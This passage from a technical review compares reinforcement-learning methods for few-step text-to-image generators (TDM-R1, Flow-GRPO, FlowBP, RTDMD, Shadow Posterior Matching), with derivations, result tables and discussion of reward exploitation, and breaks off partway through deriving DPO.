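$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{gen}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial x_{t_k}}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(-\nabla_{x_{t_k}}\tilde r_\phi+\beta_g\lambda_t\big(s_{\text{fake}}(x_t)-s_{\text{real}}(x_t)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

where $\lambda_t$ is a positive weight. The paper's version has another sign error, because it places both terms under one minus sign. That would push the generator away from the teacher, contrary to the loss from which Luo and colleagues derive it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, derive a gradient for the same kind of objective, and the two terms have opposite signs there too. TDM-R1's rising rewards and stable image quality suggest that its code uses the correct signs.

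Luo and colleagues also stop the gradient of $\phi$ to save memory and report that this doesn't affect performance. They probably treat the outputs of the surrogate's networks as constants when differentiating with respect to the sample. For a clean image $x$, whose denoised estimates are $\hat x_\phi$ and $\hat x_{\text{ref}}$, this gives

$$\nabla_x\Big(\|\hat x_{\text{ref}}-x\|^2-\|\hat x_\phi-x\|^2\Big)=2\,(\hat x_\phi-\hat x_{\text{ref}}).$$

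The image moves in the direction from the reference's estimate to the surrogate's. Computing this direction requires a forward pass through each network but no backpropagation through either.

### The moving reference and the full loop

The reference in the surrogate's log-ratio is a moving average of the surrogate's own parameters:

$$\phi_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\mu\,\phi_{\text{ref}}+(1-\mu)\,\phi.$$

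Luo and colleagues argue that a frozen reference restricts reward learning too much. One could instead copy the latest parameters into the reference at intervals, but a copy might be made when the model had fitted noise. Averaging the parameters over many updates reduces that risk.

The gradient formula helps explain the restriction. If the reference is frozen, $p_\phi$ moves steadily away from it, so $S_\phi$ grows and the factor $1-\sigma(S_\phi)$ approaches zero. The surrogate then learns very little from groups it already ranks correctly. A moving reference follows $p_\phi$, which reduces $S_\phi$ and lets learning continue.

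It also makes the surrogate reward a measure of recent change in $\phi$. If $\phi$ stopped changing, the reference would converge to it, and every sample's reward would approach the same constant. The same picture can therefore receive different scores at different points in training, so a developer has to track progress with the measured target reward rather than the surrogate's average output.

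One training iteration proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and generate 24 images in four calls each, keeping the unfinished samples.
2. Measure the target reward of each finished image.
3. Assign each image's reward to the unfinished samples on its path, compute the advantages, and update the surrogate with the group loss.
4. Update the fake score on the generator's samples.
5. Update the generator with the surrogate reward and the KL penalty.

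The moving average updates alongside the surrogate. A full system therefore uses five networks: the generator, the surrogate, the surrogate's reference, the teacher and the fake score. Luo and colleagues limit the resources needed for training with LoRA, which trains small additions to a network's weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

### Results

The main experiments use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 by 512 pixels. Training on GenEval raised the four-call student's score from 0.61 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 for the original 80-call model. Training on text accuracy raised it from 0.55 to 0.95. The table also includes Flow-GRPO and DGPO, which train the 80-call model without a surrogate. The quality measures are the same as before, plus UnifiedReward, another learned preference score.

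| Model and training reward | Calls | GenEval | Text accuracy | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Student before reward training | 4 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 5.41 | 4.05 | 0.99 | 22.36 | 3.30 |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval | 80 | 0.95 | Not given | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
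| DGPO, GenEval | 80 | 0.97 | Not given | 5.31 | 4.03 | 1.08 | 22.41 | 3.60 |
| TDM-R1, GenEval | 4 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 5.42 | 4.07 | 1.11 | 22.39 | 3.55 |
| Flow-GRPO, text | 80 | Not given | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| DGPO, text | 80 | Not given | 0.96 | 5.37 | 4.09 | 1.02 | 22.52 | 3.48 |
| TDM-R1, text | 4 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 5.45 | 4.11 | 1.09 | 22.62 | 3.51 |

Most of the GenEval gain came from tasks where the student had scored low. Its score for relative position rose from 0.23 to 0.93, for two objects with different colours from 0.44 to 0.91, and for counting from 0.49 to 0.88. Its score for a single object's colour rose only from 0.79 to 0.85, which is 0.10 below DGPO's.

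TDM-R1 left no out-of-domain metric below the student's starting value, while Flow-GRPO and DGPO lowered both the aesthetic and DeQA scores when they trained on GenEval. TDM-R1 therefore preserved basic image quality better in this test. Its advantage on preference metrics is less clear, because the student began with a higher ImageReward than the original model. DGPO raised ImageReward by 0.21 from its starting point, while TDM-R1 raised it by 0.12. DGPO also finished with a higher PickScore and UnifiedReward.

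Training on either task also improved performance on the other. The model trained on GenEval gained 0.04 in text accuracy, and the model trained on text gained 0.06 on GenEval. Luo and colleagues suggest that training on a well-chosen task could make a generator better at following instructions in general. The gains on the other task are small compared with those on the training task, and two rewards aren't much evidence for a broad effect.

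In another experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a four-call version of Z-Image, a model with 6 billion parameters, on the preference score HPSv3. It scored 9.90, compared with 7.32 for the original model at 100 calls and 9.13 for Z-Image-Turbo, an existing four-call version. It also scored higher than both on GenEval, text accuracy and four other quality measures. But the results table has no score for the TDM student before reinforcement learning. Z-Image-Turbo had its own distillation and reward training, so the 0.77 gap between the two four-call models can't be used to measure the effect of TDM-R1's surrogate.

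The two main tasks test TDM-R1's stated purpose more directly than HPSv3 does, because HPSv3 is a neural network and has a gradient. Training on ImageReward and HPS also raised those scores.

### Why the generator beats the surrogate's own pictures

The surrogate is a diffusion model, so it can also generate pictures. Luo and colleagues sampled it with 80 calls and compared it with the four-call generator that had learned from it.

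| Training reward | Model | Calls | Score on that reward | ImageReward | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Surrogate's diffusion model | 80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 4.01 |
| GenEval | TDM-R1 generator | 4 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 4.07 |
| Text accuracy | Surrogate's diffusion model | 80 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 4.05 |
| Text accuracy | TDM-R1 generator | 4 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 4.11 |

The difference of 0.03 on GenEval is small, but the generator also did better on the text task and on all five out-of-domain metrics in both experiments. Luo and colleagues compare this with findings on DPO-like methods for language models, where making a model a better source of rewards doesn't necessarily make it a better generator. The loss trains $p_\phi$ to distinguish good samples from bad ones, which $p_\phi$ can do without producing good samples itself. For example, a wrong picture can become harder for $p_\phi$ to denoise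 without the right picture becoming much more likely to appear.

The objective also allows the generator to move further than the surrogate did. If the surrogate's reference were fixed at the teacher, the best generator would be

$$p_\theta^*\propto p_{\text{teacher}}\left(\frac{p_\phi}{p_{\text{teacher}}}\right)^{\beta/\beta_g}.$$

When $\beta=\beta_g$, this is $p_\phi$. When $\beta=2\beta_g$, the generator doubles the surrogate's change in log-probability relative to the teacher. Suppose the teacher draws the right number of giraffes 60% of the time and the surrogate's model does so 80% of the time. Suppose also that all correct pictures have the same log-ratio, as do all incorrect ones. The best generator would then be right 91% of the time. TDM-R1 uses a moving reference, so the formula doesn't predict its scores, but it shows that a generator trained on a model's log-ratio can succeed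 more often than the model itself.

Training on another model's samples may also have made $p_\phi$ a worse generator. TDM-R1's surrogate trained on pictures from the four-call generator, whereas DGPO reached 0.97 with a similar loss when the diffusion model trained on its own pictures. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (Luo, 2026) argues that DGPO and related methods become unstable when training samples come from a different distribution than the model's own. These methods weight a denoising loss by the advantage. Unlike in a policy gradient, subtracting the group's mean reward then pushes the model away from the average training sample unless its denoising predictions already match those samples.

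Luo tests this argument on ordinary diffusion models, not on TDM-R1's surrogate. The argument could help explain the score of 0.89, but it doesn't show that the same drift makes the surrogate's rewards worse.

### Which comparisons test decoupling

Luo and colleagues compare TDM-R1 with five variants, mostly using training curves and sample images. TDM-R1 did best in each comparison, but several variants differ from it in more than one way.

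| Variant | Uses a separate surrogate? | What differs from TDM-R1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGPO loss on the generator | No | Source and form of the generator's update | Small early gains, then blur and decline |
| Frozen surrogate from DGPO | Yes | Updating and the samples used for reward learning | Slower gains and a lower final score |
| DGPO first, distillation afterwards | No | Order of training and source of the student's update | Fast start, then an early plateau |
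| Random sampling paths | Yes | Sampler and noise in the rewards | Slower gains and a lower final score |
| Static reference | Yes | Reference for the surrogate | Lower score and less stable training |

The closest test of decoupling is to apply the DGPO loss directly to the generator. This variant keeps TDM's distillation loss and uses the same kind of group comparison, but the comparison updates $\theta$ instead of a separate $\phi$. It fails, which shows that measured rewards and a good group loss aren't enough by themselves.

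Luo and colleagues attribute the blur to the denoising error inside that loss. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced a noisy sample. If a pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the best prediction is grey. A sampler with many calls can take a small step toward this average and then predict again, but a four-call generator has to take much larger steps and can output the blurred average itself. TDM-R1 uses the denoising error to train only the surrogate, and trains the generator with the surrogate's gradient and the distillation term.

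The DGPO experiments show a milder version of this problem. To save computation, Luo, Hu and Tang generate training images in ten steps, which leaves some blur and other flaws. They avoid training at the lowest noise levels, where the model would learn those flaws. Without this precaution, text accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the pictures looked much worse. A text reader can still read a blurry sign, so most of the damage would not have shown up in the target reward alone.

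The direct-loss experiment changes both which parameters receive the group loss and what kind of update the generator receives. It therefore shows only that decoupling works better than this particular end-to-end loss. Other losses can use measured rewards without training a few-step generator to minimise denoising error, and Xiu and Li later reran TDM-R1 to compare it with one of them.

Luo's later method for ordinary diffusion models replaces a learned reward gradient with an estimate from individual images, and he gives a mathematical reason why this simpler approach doesn't carry over to TDM. In ordinary diffusion models, the network's derivative depends only on the noisy sample, so averaging over many images gives the correct product of the derivative and the reward gradient. In few-step TDM, the derivative also depends on the clean prediction that led to the noisy sample, so the average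 of the product differs from the product of the averages. This argument doesn't rule out policy gradients or other ways of using measured rewards.

The frozen-surrogate experiment tests updating the surrogate rather than separating it from the generator, since both versions keep the two separate. Luo and colleagues say the frozen version did worse because its surrogate can't adapt to the few-step generator's current strengths and weaknesses, and because it learned from images with a different distribution. DGPO also trained the frozen surrogate on finished images, whereas TDM-R1's surrogate learns from samples at every stage of generation. A cleaner test of updating would train TDM-R1's surrogate on the few-step generator's samples, freeze a copy partway through, and then continue one run with the frozen copy and another with a surrogate that keeps updating.

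A developer could instead apply reinforcement learning to the slow model and then distil it. In an experiment that did this, the student improved quickly but levelled off below TDM-R1. Luo and colleagues say the teacher limited the student's performance. Yet the published DGPO models score 0.97 on GenEval and 0.96 on text accuracy, both higher than TDM-R1. If the experiment used teachers of similar quality, the student must have lost some of that performance during distillation. Because TDM-R1 continues to measure rewards, it can correct mistakes that appear only in the four-call student and that a distillation loss may not penalise much.

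Random paths also led to slower learning and a lower final score, which is consistent with the argument about reward noise. But changing the sampler can change the pictures as well as the accuracy of their rewards. Deterministic sampling also outperformed random sampling in the DGPO experiments, and Luo, Hu and Tang attribute this partly to better training images. An experiment could isolate the effect of reward noise by keeping TDM-R1's deterministic sampler and adding random errors to the rewards of the unfinished samples.

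The static-reference experiment comes closest to changing only one component. It supports the moving average specifically, because in both versions the surrogate is separate from the generator and keeps learning from new rewards.

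## Optimising the measured reward without a surrogate

Applying the DGPO loss directly to a four-call generator made its images blurry, but there are other ways to train on measured rewards. Comparing these with the exact gradient of the expected reward shows what each one needs and leaves out.

### The reward gradient, call by call

Take a generator that makes a picture in $K$ calls at noise levels $1=s_1>s_2>\dots>s_K>0$. It starts from pure noise $z_1$. Each call estimates a clean picture, and the sampler mixes that estimate with fresh Gaussian noise $\xi_j$ to make the next input:

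$$\hat x_j=f_\theta(z_j,s_j,c),\qquad z_{j+1}=(1-s_{j+1})\,\hat x_j+s_{j+1}\,\xi_j.$$

The last estimate is the finished picture $x$. Xiu and Li give the gradient for this sampler, with each input $z_j$ held fixed in the derivatives:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,c)\,\frac{1-s_{j+1}}{s_{j+1}}\Big(\frac{\partial f_\theta(z_j,s_j,c)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\xi_j\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f_\theta(z_K,s_K,c)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x r(x,c)\Big].$$

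The sum covers the calls followed by noise, and computing it requires only the reward's value. If the noise after a call made a giraffe clearer and the finished picture scored well, the update shifts that call's output towards a clearer giraffe. Xiu and Li use noise levels of 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5, so the fractions for the first three calls are 0.11, 0.33 and 1. The input to the second call is 10% estimate and 90% noise, which makes the effect of the first call's estimate hard to detect.

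The final term covers the last call and contains the reward's gradient, so it contributes nothing when the reward is an object counter. Losing this term matters more with four calls than with 80, because the last of the four starts from an input that is still half noise and determines much of the picture.

### Reward backpropagation

When the reward is differentiable, backpropagation can train the earlier calls as well as the last. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies this route for models with long sampling chains. Memory is one difficulty. Backpropagation also multiplies the gradient by a matrix of derivatives at each step, so changes in its size can compound. If each matrix stretched the gradient by 20%, the gradient would be about 80 times as large after 24 steps.

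Their method, FlowBP, first runs the whole sampler without tracking gradients and saves the partly denoised pictures. It then reruns a few of the steps with gradients on. The finished picture is the starting noise minus the sum of all the steps, each of which is a step size $h_i$ times the network's output $v_\theta$. The simplest version of FlowBP treats the input to each step as a constant, which gives

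$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\approx-\sum_{i\in\mathcal A}h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of rerun steps. This needs memory only for those steps and has no product of matrices, but it ignores how a change in one step alters the inputs to later ones. Two other versions restore one such link. Wang and colleagues call the shortened path a "surrogate trajectory", but it stands in for the sampler, not for the reward.

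In the FlowBP experiments, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained with HPS v2.1 as the reward. The original model scored 0.288, and the three versions of FlowBP reached between 0.394 and 0.400. ReFL, the simplest approach, backpropagates through a single step and achieved most of the gain, reaching 0.387. ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose from 0.95 to at least 1.43 with FlowBP and to 1.38 with ReFL.

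The same preference reward helped much less on tasks checked by an object detector. On another model, FLUX.1-dev, the best version of FlowBP raised the overall GenEval score from 63.3% to 69.9%, but the counting score only from 70.3% to 71.9%. Flow-GRPO, which trained on the detector's output, raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%. The models differ, but the gap suggests that a developer who mainly wants correct counts should train on counts, which plain backpropagation cannot do.

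### Flow-GRPO

Flow-GRPO gets by with reward values because it makes every sampling step random. It adds Gaussian noise at each step and adjusts the step's mean $\mu_\theta$ so that the pictures at each noise level keep the same distribution. The next picture is then $\mu_\theta(x_i)+\sigma_i\xi_i$, which has a log-probability that a program can compute. A picture whose reward gives it an advantage $A$ within its group contributes

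$$A\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\xi_i}{\sigma_i}$$

to the update. Each step moves towards the noise it received if the picture beat the group's average, and away from it otherwise. The KL penalty is also easy to compute, because the trained model and the original take steps with the same variance. At each step it is $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2/2\sigma_i^2$.

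Neither part carries over well to a few-step generator. Flow-GRPO's adjustment to the mean assumes that the network predicts an average over possible clean pictures, as an ordinary diffusion model does. A few-step generator outputs one sharp picture instead, so the adjusted sampler would no longer be a random version of the original. The step-by-step KL penalty needs a reference that takes the same steps as the generator, and the 80-call teacher doesn't. Few-step methods therefore rely on the noise their sampler already adds and compare the generator's whole distribution of pictures with the teacher's, as TDM-R1 does.

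The updates are also noisy in ordinary diffusion models. A picture may score well because of the noise at one step, but Flow-GRPO reinforces the noise at every step, including steps where it made the picture worse. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) argue that most of each update is noise that doesn't affect the reward, and that this noise causes features unrelated to the reward to drift. In their long Flow-GRPO runs without a KL penalty, the style of the pictures drifted and grid-like patterns appeared and disappeared.

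### Finite differences

The method that McAllister and colleagues propose instead compares pairs of similar pictures. It starts two samples from the same noise and adds a little fresh randomness along the way, enough to move or swap some details while mostly keeping the layout. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the finished pictures and $\Delta r$ the difference between their rewards. The method trains every step on both paths to move in the direction

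$$\frac{\Delta r\,\Delta x}{\|\Delta x\|^2},$$

which always points from the worse picture to the better one. If the reward is roughly linear between the two pictures, with gradient $g$, then $\Delta r\approx g^\top\Delta x$, and the product of this direction with $g$ is $(g^\top\Delta x)^2/\|\Delta x\|^2$. This is never negative, so every pair gives a direction that raises the reward or leaves it unchanged.

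That guarantee applies to the finished picture, but the training changes earlier steps. McAllister and colleagues assume that a change to a half-denoised picture mostly survives the remaining steps. They give a condition under which this is true on average and acknowledge that counterexamples exist.

The experiments train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward that combines PickScore and a vision-language model's judgement of whether the picture matches the prompt. The table shows scores on OneIG-Bench, a separate test of prompt alignment.

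| Training method | After 200 epochs | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| Flow-GRPO with an improved random sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| The same sampler with finite differences | 82.14 | 83.07 |
| Full finite-difference method | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| Reward gradient in place of the finite difference | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| Reward gradient backpropagated through the sampling steps | 66.69 | 68.78 |

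The finite differences mainly made training faster. Most of the improvement in the highest score came from the better sampler, which Flow-GRPO can use too.

The last two rows help show whether a surrogate is needed. Both parts of the reward are differentiable, so McAllister and colleagues could replace the finite difference with the true reward gradient, but this brought no improvement. If reward values from pairs of pictures work as well as the exact gradient, training a second network to supply a gradient may be unnecessary for a model like this one. Backpropagating the same gradient through the sampling chain did far worse, which is consistent with the multiplying derivatives that FlowBP avoids. However, these runs used 40 sampling steps, and a separate speed test used 10. The results may not carry over to a four-call generator, where a small random change has fewer steps to act through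 and the map from noise to picture is steeper.

McAllister and colleagues also trained on human choices without a reward model. One of them compared 3,200 pairs of new pictures over 50 rounds of training, which took about four hours, or 4.5 seconds per pair. That is within the range of 700 to 5,500 comparisons per task that Christiano and colleagues used with a learned reward, so a surrogate may save less human labour when the direct method is efficient. But the evidence is sample pictures judged by eye, from a run that used only one person's preferences.

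### Combining values and gradients

Huang and colleagues' method, RTDMD, combines a policy gradient for the three calls followed by noise with backpropagation through the reward for the last call, as the exact gradient requires. A KL penalty keeps the generator close to the teacher.

They reduce the noise in the policy gradient by limiting which calls vary between pictures generated for the same prompt. Within each such group, two randomly chosen calls receive different noise for each picture, while the remaining noisy call receives the same noise for every picture. Differences in reward then come mainly from the two chosen calls, and only those calls receive a policy-gradient update.

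Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on CLIPScore (a measure of how well a picture matches its prompt), PickScore and HPS v2. PickScore rose from 22.51 after distillation to 23.45 with the policy gradient alone, and to 23.57 with the last-call gradient added. The last-call gradient accounted for about a tenth of the total gain in PickScore and left HPS v2 almost unchanged, at 0.3456 compared with 0.3459.

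When a reward has no gradient, RTDMD loses the last-call term, so only the KL penalty trains the last call. One remedy is to train on several rewards at once. Huang and colleagues trained a four-call FLUX.2 model on GenEval together with three differentiable scores, and its GenEval score was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the existing four-call version. The three other scores can improve the last call's pictures, but they don't train it to draw the correct number of objects.

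### A critic that reduces noise

The latent critic of Liang and colleagues is between these methods and a surrogate. It uses a learned prediction to reduce noise in the updates, which are still based on the measured reward.

Liang and colleagues compared it with GRPO over 300 iterations, generating the same number of pictures per iteration with each method. The critic needs only one picture per prompt, so its runs covered more prompts. The first five rows of the table come from training on the listed reward alone, and the last three from training on CLIPScore, HPS v2.1 and GenEval together.

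| Model and measure | GRPO | Latent critic |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, GenEval | 0.589 | 0.639 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPS v2.1 | 0.378 | 0.391 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.962 | 0.976 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 0.565 | 0.588 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPS v2.1 | 0.360 | 0.364 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, three rewards: GenEval | 0.771 | 0.924 |
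| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, three rewards: HPS v2.1 | 0.339 | 0.313 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, three rewards: CLIPScore | 0.280 | 0.277 |

With a single reward, the critic always did slightly better than GRPO. With three rewards, it did much better on GenEval, but its gain on HPS v2.1 was about a sixth smaller than GRPO's, so part of the difference may come from balancing the rewards differently. The wider range of prompts probably doesn't explain the critic's advantage, because DDPO also used one picture per prompt and did worse than both. With the larger model, DDPO failed to train at all on some tasks.

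The critic is useful only if it is good. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Liang and colleagues trained it alone for 15 iterations before letting it influence the generator. Without this warm-up, the GenEval score was 0.542, below GRPO's 0.589. Three critics that took decoded images instead of latents as input gave HPS v2.1 scores between 0.332 and 0.361, also below GRPO's.

### Shadow Posterior Matching

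Of these value-only methods, only finite differences gives the last call of a few-step generator its own reward direction, but its tests used longer chains. Xiu and Li designed Shadow Posterior Matching (SPM) to give every call its own reward direction by working backwards from finished pictures.

It takes a finished picture $x$ with a measured reward and adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ to turn it into a possible input for the call at noise level $s$:

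$$y_s=(1-s)x+s\epsilon.$$

Many finished pictures could have produced the same noisy input $y_s$, which Xiu and Li call a shadow input. The shadow posterior is the distribution of those pictures given $y_s$. If those with high rewards tend to differ from the others in some direction, the call should move its output in that direction.

Suppose that half of the pictures that could have produced $y_s$ have four giraffes and half have three, and that they are otherwise identical. Their average, $m(y_s)$, has a half-transparent fourth giraffe. A picture with four giraffes has an advantage of 1, and adding $x-m(y_s)$ to the average makes the fourth giraffe opaque. A picture with three has an advantage of −1, and adding $x-m(y_s)$ removes the fourth giraffe. The negative advantage reverses this direction, so both pictures push the call towards drawing four.

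The choice of $m(y_s)$ as the starting point is what keeps the pictures sharp. For any other reference picture $b$, the average push would be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,(x-b)\mid y_s\big]=\mathrm{Cov}(A,x\mid y_s)+\mathbb{E}[A\mid y_s]\,\big(m(y_s)-b\big).$$

The covariance contains the information about the reward, and the second term disappears when $b=m(y_s)$. If $b$ were instead the call's own sharp output, the second term would pull that output towards the blurred average whenever the mean advantage given $y_s$ was positive. For example, suppose the group also contains much worse pictures, so that pictures with three and four giraffes both have an advantage of 1. There is then no reason to prefer either, but a call that drew four giraffes would still move towards the average, in which the fourth giraffe is half-transparent.

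*GDMD* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates where the distillation gradient would move each picture, measures the reward at that point, and trains the generator towards it if the reward improves. Xiu and Li argue that this method keeps some of the blur because it uses an earlier copy of the generator as its reference. In tests on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the four-call generator's aesthetic score was 5.87, compared with 5.77 for distillation alone, so any blur wasn't large enough to lower that score. *GDMD* doesn't report DeQA, which is more sensitive to damaged detail.

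Xiu and Li connect the covariance to the reward gradient with a lemma. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of $x$ given $y_s$. Then

$$C^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,(x-m(y_s))\mid y_s\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x r(x)\mid y_s\big]$$

if either of two conditions is met: the reward is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant, or the shadow posterior is Gaussian and the reward is smooth with an integrable gradient. The left side is the slope of a linear regression of the reward on the picture, so SPM estimates a gradient by fitting a straight line to rewards, one noisy input at a time. It keeps no fitted reward from one update to the next.

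GenEval and text accuracy meet neither condition, because they change in jumps. The jumps may be a smaller problem than the images not being Gaussian. In the one-number example, where $x$ is Gaussian and the reward is a step, the regression slope is exactly the correct 0.242. Pictures that have either three or four giraffes are not Gaussian, and the lemma's equality fails for them because the detector's average gradient is zero while the regression still gives a useful direction, from three giraffes to four.

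A straight line can also miss the best direction. Suppose the prompt asks for three giraffes and the possible pictures have two, three or four with equal probability. Pictures with two or four get the same partial credit, so the line is flat. If the call produced a picture with four giraffes, SPM would not push it to remove one at that input. The true gradient of a smooth version of the reward would, because it would apply to that picture instead of to the average over the posterior.

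A second lemma shows that training on noised finished pictures exactly matches the inputs in real use if and only if every call before the last already produces outputs with the same distribution as the finished pictures. SPM therefore adds a term, which Xiu and Li call endpoint matching, that pulls the outputs of each earlier call towards that distribution.

To write the whole update, let $D_T$ be the teacher's estimate of the clean picture, $D_q$ the fake score's estimate for finished pictures, and $D_s$ the fake score's estimate for the outputs of the call being trained. Let $\hat y$ be that call's output with noise added. The update moves the output in the direction

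$$a_1A\,\big(x-D_q(y_s)\big)+a_2\Big[\beta\big(D_T(\hat y)-D_s(\hat y)\big)+\gamma\big(D_q(\hat y)-D_s(\hat y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL anchor, $\gamma$ is the strength of endpoint matching, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are positive scaling factors. The fake score's estimate $D_q(y_s)$ takes the place of the unknown average $m(y_s)$. The covariance matrix $C$ is also unknown, so $a_1$ divides by the squared distance between the sample and that estimate.

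Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Generate 24 finished pictures for each prompt in four calls, measure their rewards and compute the advantages.
2. Train the fake score on the finished pictures and on the outputs of one call.
3. Choose one of the four noise levels at random, add fresh noise to the finished pictures, and run the generator once on each.
4. Move its outputs in the direction above. At the lowest noise level, leave out endpoint matching.

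The system needs three networks (the generator, the teacher and the fake score), compared with five for TDM-R1.

### Rerunning TDM-R1

Xiu and Li compared SPM with RTDMD and TDM-R1 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They implemented all three in one codebase, following the official code for RTDMD and TDM-R1, and started each from the same four-call student. The first score column below shows the training reward on test prompts, and the other columns show scores on DrawBench.

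| Training reward | Method | Score on that reward | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Student | GenEval 0.69, text 0.59, PickScore 21.78 | 5.50 | 4.16 | 1.09 | 22.48 |
| GenEval | RTDMD | 0.77 | 5.52 | 4.15 | 0.97 | 22.30 |
| GenEval | TDM-R1 | 0.86 | 5.28 | 3.52 | 0.86 | 21.90 |
| GenEval | SPM | 0.94 | 5.30 | 4.09 | 1.07 | 22.49 |
| Text accuracy | RTDMD | 0.92 | 5.37 | 3.54 | 0.74 | 21.65 |
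| Text accuracy | TDM-R1 | 0.95 | 5.50 | 4.10 | 1.10 | 22.43 |
| Text accuracy | SPM | 0.96 | 5.59 | 4.21 | 1.14 | 22.63 |
| PickScore | RTDMD | 23.36 | 6.07 | 4.27 | 1.25 | 23.64 |
| PickScore | TDM-R1 | 23.18 | 5.76 | 4.21 | 1.34 | 23.43 |
| PickScore | SPM | 23.84 | 6.34 | 4.21 | 1.32 | 24.04 |

SPM had the highest training reward on all three tasks. As expected from the exact gradient, RTDMD beat TDM-R1 on PickScore, which is differentiable and can train the last call, and lost to it on the other two rewards, which can't. The missing last-call term may not fully explain the losses, since it supplied only a tenth of the PickScore gain in Huang and colleagues' own test. Noise in the policy gradient may matter as much.

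Xiu and Li attribute TDM-R1's results to its surrogate. They argue that GenEval and text accuracy are hard for a network to fit, and that the generator exploits the surrogate wherever the fit is poor. The GenEval results are consistent with this. TDM-R1's generator gained less on the detector's score than SPM's did, while its DeQA score fell from 4.16 to 3.52 and its ImageReward score from 1.09 to 0.86.

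On the text task, however, TDM-R1 reached 0.95 with almost no change in the other measures, although Xiu and Li name text accuracy as one of the rewards that cause noticeable hacking. RTDMD, which has no surrogate, lowered DeQA to 3.54 on the same task, so a fall of that size can have causes other than a surrogate. A direct test would check whether the surrogate's rankings diverge from the detector's during training as the pictures get worse, but the existing comparison includes only the generator's final measures.

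The choice of student may also have put TDM-R1 at a disadvantage. Its original student adds no noise between calls. The rerun used a student from DMD2, a later version of distribution matching distillation, and this student's sampler adds noise after each of the first three calls. The added noise makes the surrogate's training labels noisier, and Luo and colleagues had already found that random paths slowed TDM-R1 and lowered its final score. With its original student, TDM-R1 scored 0.92 on GenEval and kept DeQA at 4.07.

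The comparison also comes from SPM's own developers, Xiu and Li, and gives a single result for each setting. SPM's lead of 0.01 on text accuracy depends on details of its design. Without endpoint matching, it scored 0.95 on text accuracy and 1.06 on ImageReward, no better than TDM-R1 on either measure. When Xiu and Li replaced the per-sample scaling with a fixed value for each noise level, text accuracy fell to 0.91. SPM's lead on GenEval is large enough that such details are less likely to explain all of it.

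### Exploiting the measured reward

Training without a surrogate avoids the surrogate's fitting errors, but the generator can still exploit the text reader or object detector that measures the reward. In Xiu and Li's run with a weak KL anchor, which used SPM and no learned reward, text accuracy rose to 0.98 while ImageReward fell to −1.50. That fall is far larger than any in TDM-R1's results.

It also makes the GenEval comparison harder to interpret, because the rerun tested each method at only one anchor strength. TDM-R1's lower quality might come from errors in its surrogate, an anchor too weak for the new student, or both. Running each method at several anchor strengths and comparing picture quality at equal GenEval scores would help separate these explanations.

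Liang and colleagues found that direct training exploited the object detector in a different way. Their generator drew the requested objects but simplified or omitted the background, which GenEval doesn't penalise. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at similar reward levels the pictures had much the same faults with or without it. Training on HPS v2.1 as well as GenEval restored richer scenes and delayed the problem. With enough training, the generator could still come to rely on the shortcuts, so they recommend stopping early.

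## Whether two stages learn more than one from the same preference data

An image system can run an object detector on every new picture, but a language-model developer often has only a fixed set of human comparisons. The developer can either fit a reward model to these comparisons and train the generator on its predictions, or use DPO to train the generator on the comparisons directly. The question is which method makes better use of the data.

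### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same formula as TDM-R1's surrogate, in which the reward equals $\beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(c)$ and $p^*$ is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, connect this optimum to older models of human choice, in which a person weighs the reward of an action against a cost for departing from a default. The term with $Z(c)$ cancels when an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts the remaining difference in rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss and replaces the unknown $p^*$ with the generator:

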